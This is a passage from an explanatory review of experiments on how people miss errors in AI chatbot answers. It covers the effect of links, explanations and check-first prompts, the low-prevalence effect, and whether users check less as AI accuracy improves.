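A smaller study by Kim and colleagues shows how a source can help. They watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the first square got one grain and the number doubled on each square after that. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

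Follow-up prompts to ChatGPT helped less. In the second half of each session, participants in this small study went through the same questions again, using prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

Links can make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who don't check them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Including reference links increased people's trust in the answers about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

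Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share the answers, not whether people noticed errors, so their result doesn't conflict with the lower miss rate that Kim and colleagues found with links. A link can make an answer look credible to everyone and still help the few who open it. A fake link still raises trust among readers who don't open it, but it gives no reader any evidence.

### Evidence and verdicts

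Irons and colleagues interpret their results using research on automation, which distinguishes machines that gather information from machines that also recommend a decision. Passages give readers evidence to compare with the answer. An AI explanation usually also includes a verdict that the answer is right. If the AI gives this verdict whether or not the answer is true, the verdict adds no information.

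Under the earlier rule, showing the relevant passage makes a check more worthwhile because it reduces the effort involved. An explanation that always supports the answer makes a check seem less worthwhile, because it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error without changing the actual chance. Both save time, but only the passage makes it easier to find out whether the answer is wrong.

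This account fits the main results of both experiments and the finding by Nahar and colleagues that search results made people better at recognizing false answers. But some other results suggest it is too simple.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts judged claims and an AI's verdicts on them, with evidence available. They evaluated the AI's output successfully with or without an explanation, and the explanations did not necessarily lead them to accept wrong verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the same experiment, adds that people used the evidence less often when they had an explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

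The results may differ because the evidence was easier to reach in this experiment, where it was on the same screen as the claim and the explanations referred to it. In the experiment with Theta, people had to open a web page and find the relevant part. They opened links slightly less often when they also had an explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant. A verdict may therefore do less harm when the evidence is in view. However, in Si and colleagues' experiment, people given both explanations and passages seemed to catch fewer errors than those given passages alone.

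*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Readers can test each step of a worked calculation, for example, but they would have to look up every fact in an unfamiliar paragraph. The value of an explanation or source therefore depends on whether readers can use it to test the answer.

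People don't always check an explanation, even when checking is easy. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted those answers. One was for the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Another was for the answer that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but it gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

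People followed 70% of these self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions that had them may also have differed in other ways. People could notice that 83 is more than 64 without a source or special knowledge. Contradictions may be among the easier errors to catch, but most people in this experiment apparently didn't notice them or didn't act on them.

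Having an AI give the best case both for and against an answer might help. Irons and colleagues report that such explanations have shown promise when people check claims, but that they reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. Readers would no longer get a one-sided verdict, but they would still have to decide which case was better, and both could contain false statements.

### Prompts that make people think first

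Evidence helps only if people look at it. Cognitive forcing is meant to make them look by interrupting them before they accept an answer. For instance, a tool might ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

Prompts to check work differently from links or explanations because they needn't give people new information. If someone could have caught an error but didn't think about it, a prompt might be enough. It can't help someone who doesn't know the answer and has nowhere to look it up.

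In a well-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that prompts forcing people to think reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. The *Communications of the ACM* article "Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think" reports that people disliked the prompts but did better with them when a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions. Those who already tended to reason carefully benefited most. The article also warns that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if the effort improves their decisions.

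*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of prompt meant to make people stop and think did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. If this pattern is general, such prompts are least effective for the people who most need them.

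### Two prompts in AI-assisted writing

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two forcing prompts for people who use AI to write. Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of work, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each, an AI presented a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, another left out an essential step, and the third included irrelevant steps.

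Before people gave their final feedback, Ghosh and colleagues had one group choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got neither prompt. The researchers then checked whether people's written feedback identified the error, or reported one where there was none.

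People prompted to look for assumptions had the lowest miss rate, and people prompted to consider what might go wrong had the highest. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people without a prompt. The false-alarm rate was highest without a prompt and lowest with the assumptions prompt, but none of these differences were significant.

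Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. Their data support the claim that it worked better than the what-if prompt, but not that it worked better than no prompt. The difference in miss rates could even be partly due to the what-if prompt making users miss more errors.

The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts its main analysis. It puts the assumptions group last in accuracy instead of first, and it makes people look more accurate on the tasks with errors than on those without, instead of less accurate. The second analysis may have counted accurate feedback as inaccurate, so a correction or a new experiment would help settle what the prompt does.

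Even the group without a prompt to check had unusual reasons to be careful, because Ghosh and colleagues asked everyone to rate how ready the AI's work was and offered a bonus for good feedback. In ordinary use, when nobody asks for a review, a prompt could have a larger effect, or people could dismiss it without checking.

People were poor judges of how well the prompts worked. They rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce the miss rate. Similarly, participants who received AI explanations in the conservation experiment found them useful but missed most of the errors. A company that chooses features by asking users what they like could therefore choose ones that don't help users find mistakes.

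The assumptions prompt may have done better because it was more specific. An AI wrote the prompt's multiple-choice options separately for each step of the plan, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. In interviews with another 12 people, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. The assumptions prompt led the participant back to one step of the plan that seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Similarly, a list of error types led scientists to notice invented citations.

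Liao and Sundar's button for checking a health chatbot's claims both interrupted users and showed them evidence, but they tested it only on false claims. A fuller test would show people right and wrong answers, each with the relevant passage on screen, and require only some people to compare the answer with the passage before accepting it. If that group accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, the others must have overlooked evidence they could have used.

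## Does the problem shrink as AI answers become more accurate?

As AI answers become more accurate, people should accept fewer wrong ones, but that number may fall less than the error rate does. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the second worry. No experiment seems to have tested it with written answers at error rates as low as those of current tools, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

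### Fewer errors, more of them missed

The share of answers that are wrong and accepted by the user equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user misses. If 10% of answers are wrong and the user misses half the errors, the user accepts 5 wrong answers in 100. If the error rate falls to 5% but the user misses 80% of errors, the user still accepts 4.

| Error rate | Miss rate | Wrong answers accepted per 100 answers |
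|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 80% | 4 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8 |

When the error rate halves, people accept more errors per answer only if their miss rate more than doubles. That can't happen if the miss rate is already above 50%, as it was in many of the experiments described earlier. But people may use a more accurate tool more often. If accepted errors fall from 5 to 4 per 100 answers, someone who asks over 25% more questions still ends up with more false beliefs than before.

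When a model becomes more accurate, users can miss a larger share of its errors without becoming less careful, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose a model makes 10 errors, 5 obvious and 5 subtle, and a user misses 1 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones, a miss rate of 50%. If a better model makes only the 5 subtle errors, the same user still misses 4 of them, and the miss rate rises to 80%. To test whether rarity itself makes people miss more errors, researchers have to keep the errors equally hard to spot and change only how often they appear.

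### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target was present in a visual search task. People missed 7% of targets when one was present in half of the searches and 30% when one was present in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Even so, in 1,000 searches, people would miss 35 targets when targets were present in 50% of searches and only 3 when they were present in 1%.

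The low-prevalence effect also occurs among professionals. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which experts missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, and their decision criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the criterion, so the true average shift may be smaller.

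According to one leading account, people who expect few targets in a search need more evidence before they identify one, and they stop searching sooner. By analogy, someone who expects few AI errors would need more evidence of an error before rejecting an answer, and would spend less time checking it.

However, the effect may be weaker for chatbot users, who seldom get immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each search whether they had been right. In some tasks without feedback, the shift disappeared. But feedback seems to work by teaching people that targets are rare, and chatbot users can pick up a similar expectation from news reports or friends.

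The effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it "particularly stubborn" and tests a remedy in which researchers insert known targets and give people feedback on them. An AI tool could similarly plant errors and then reveal them, but a user who left before the correction would be left with a false answer.

Adding more reviewers may not help much either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who all see few targets can make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out.

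### The closest test with AI

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated AI that marked images instead of writing answers. People had to say whether an image contained a perfect T among similar shapes. The AI boxed any shape it identified as a T, but sometimes it boxed the wrong shape, missed the T or did both. In the experiment with the widest range of error rates, 208 people each judged 120 images without feedback, and the AI was right between 50% and 95% of the time.

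People's overall accuracy rose from 87% with the least accurate AI to 97% with the most accurate one. But they caught significantly fewer false boxes when the AI was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time, even though they only had to look at the shape inside the box to check it.

The results for two of the intermediate groups show how both things can happen at once:

| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
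|---|---|---|
| False boxes that people accepted | 6% | 11% |
| Unmarked targets that people missed | 34% | 48% |
| Errors of these two kinds per 100 images | 20 | 6.7 |
| Errors that people accepted per 100 images (calculated) | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The AI made two-thirds fewer of these errors, but the number people accepted fell by only half. These figures are rough because each person in the 90% group saw only four errors of each kind. Matzen and colleagues conclude that accuracy had little or no effect on how many unmarked targets people missed.

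The later experiments, whose participants were less strictly selected, gave mixed results. In two of them, people using a more accurate AI caught more false boxes but did worse on images where the AI had both boxed the wrong shape and missed the T. Some AI errors may therefore be harder to catch when they are rare, but this evidence is too inconsistent to estimate how much harder.

Users' beliefs about an AI's accuracy may matter as well as the accuracy itself. Among people whose AI was right half of the time, those who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. But people gave their estimates at the end, and someone who had missed many errors would naturally think the AI had made few.

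### Why a sensible user would check less

A user who weighs the cost of checking against its benefits should also miss a larger share of errors as AI improves. In Lijo's model, such a user stops checking when another minute would no longer be worthwhile. With a better AI, that point comes sooner. In the earlier example, where an uncaught error in a draft costs ten hours, the model gives these results:

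| Drafts with an error | Time spent checking | Miss rate | Drafts with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 17% | 0.85% |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 85% | 0.85% |

A more accurate AI saves this user time but doesn't reduce uncaught errors until fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. At that point the user stops checking altogether. In the model, making checks quicker does reduce uncaught errors, which is a reason to show people the relevant source passage even if the AI is already accurate.

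The result depends on users checking answers in the first place. Someone who accepts every answer already misses every error, so they accept fewer errors as the AI makes fewer. Pew found that people rarely open the sources in AI summaries, which suggests that many users accept nearly everything. Complacency can do more harm among people who now check carefully, such as lawyers and doctors, because they have more checking to give up.

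These numbers assume that the user knows the error rate. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong belief about that rate only on an AI reviewer, so the results may not apply to people. The reviewer had nine figures to check in each brief. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

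### What people learn from errors they see

People use an AI less after seeing it make mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the ten attempts failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others.

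People then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and only people who had bid at least that much paid it and used the AI. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If a bid equals 50 cents times the expected chance of success, people expected the AI to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time. They had seen it succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, so they seem to have responded only weakly to errors. However, they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have bid less because they doubted their own skill or didn't want to make the effort.

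Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off the AI more, because such errors are more surprising and make the AI seem unpredictable. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who saw errors on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, but the difference was not statistically significant. So people learned from the number of errors, but it's unclear whether they also learned from the kind of task they occurred on. The comparison averages bids across new diagrams, so it doesn't show whether people learned which diagrams the AI was likely to get wrong.

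The experiment also made learning unusually easy. Participants saw whether each attempt had succeeded, earned 10 cents for predicting the result correctly, and got a summary of the AI's performance before they bid. Outside the experiment, a person who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong. As errors become rarer, users also get fewer chances to learn where they occur.

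### Are the remaining errors harder for users too?

Researchers now struggle to find questions that current chatbots get wrong. Yazan and colleagues had to write most of their questions themselves. Newer models often correctly answered most of the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used. If better models eliminate the easy errors first, the remaining ones will be harder for users to catch.

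The one question that Yazan and colleagues kept from a public collection illustrates this. It asked which global investment firm had committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. No firm had, but many sources described similar events, such as an investment by another kind of company or in another year. A user who looked for confirmation would find the same near matches that misled the chatbots.

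Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* classified 1,497 wrong answers about the news from six commercial chatbots. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it answered from a related source that described different facts. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always gave the right answer. If an answer accurately describes the wrong source, opening that source may make the user more confident in the error.

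Some direct evidence also suggests that AI tends to make mistakes on questions that people find hard. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked claims about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Without its help, they correctly judged 71.3% of the claims it got right and a smaller majority, 61.5%, of those it got wrong.

Seeing the AI's answers may not help people when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on the items the model got right. On the items it got wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

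However, AI sometimes fails on questions that people find easy. Anthis and colleagues point out that AI systems can miscount the letters in a common word, which almost anyone can check. The errors that remain as AI improves are probably harder to catch on average, but some will still be obvious to a user who checks the answer.

### Longer studies

Studies that follow people over time suggest that they come to see AI as more capable. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable, although their trust also depended more on context. Neither result shows that people missed more errors, and greater trust may be justified if the tools have improved or people have learned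 to use them better.

A four-week study described by the MIT Media Lab measured how well people could tell real news items from fake ones. People judged the items better with AI help, but by week four, after using AI, they did worse on their own than they had at the start. They mainly became worse at recognizing fake items, while their accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. This looks more like a reduced ability to tell fake from real than a general change in suspicion. But the decline was in judging news without AI, and people may respond differently to errors in an AI's own answers.

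Researchers also need to observe whether people check less as their trust grows. *Safety Nudges* (2026) was a two-week field study of a browser extension that warns chatbot users about risks. It asked participants afterward whether they now checked answers more. Self-reports like these can be unreliable, as Yazan and colleagues found when they compared what participants said with browser logs.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the earlier work it reviews doesn't directly test whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. It suggests that checking may be a routine that doesn't depend on trust. If so, people who habitually check may keep checking as AI improves. Companies could test this by comparing how often the same users open sources before and after a model upgrade.

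### How far laboratory results carry over

Miss rates from laboratory experiments are poor estimates of how often people miss AI errors in ordinary use. Experimenters often make 30% to 50% of the answers wrong, while the error rate for everyday questions is probably below 9%. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, these experiments understate the everyday miss rate. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with AI almost stop saying "I don't know", but they acknowledge that this result is untested for an AI that is usually right.

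Participants also know that researchers are studying their responses, and many experiments ask them to judge each AI answer directly. Both probably make them more careful than they would be in everyday use. Many experiments used older models, whose errors may have been easier to spot than those of current models.

Other features of laboratory studies could make them overestimate how often users miss errors in ordinary use. Most participants are paid a small amount to work on questions they didn't choose. Someone who asks about their own job or their child's illness has more reason to check the answer and may know enough to notice an error. But people also ask chatbots about things they don't understand, so they won't always have that knowledge.

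Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more reliable because both groups work under the same artificial conditions. But they can still mislead if a design only makes people more suspicious. For example, the randomly placed first-person hedges described earlier helped when half the answers were wrong, but would lower accuracy at everyday error rates.
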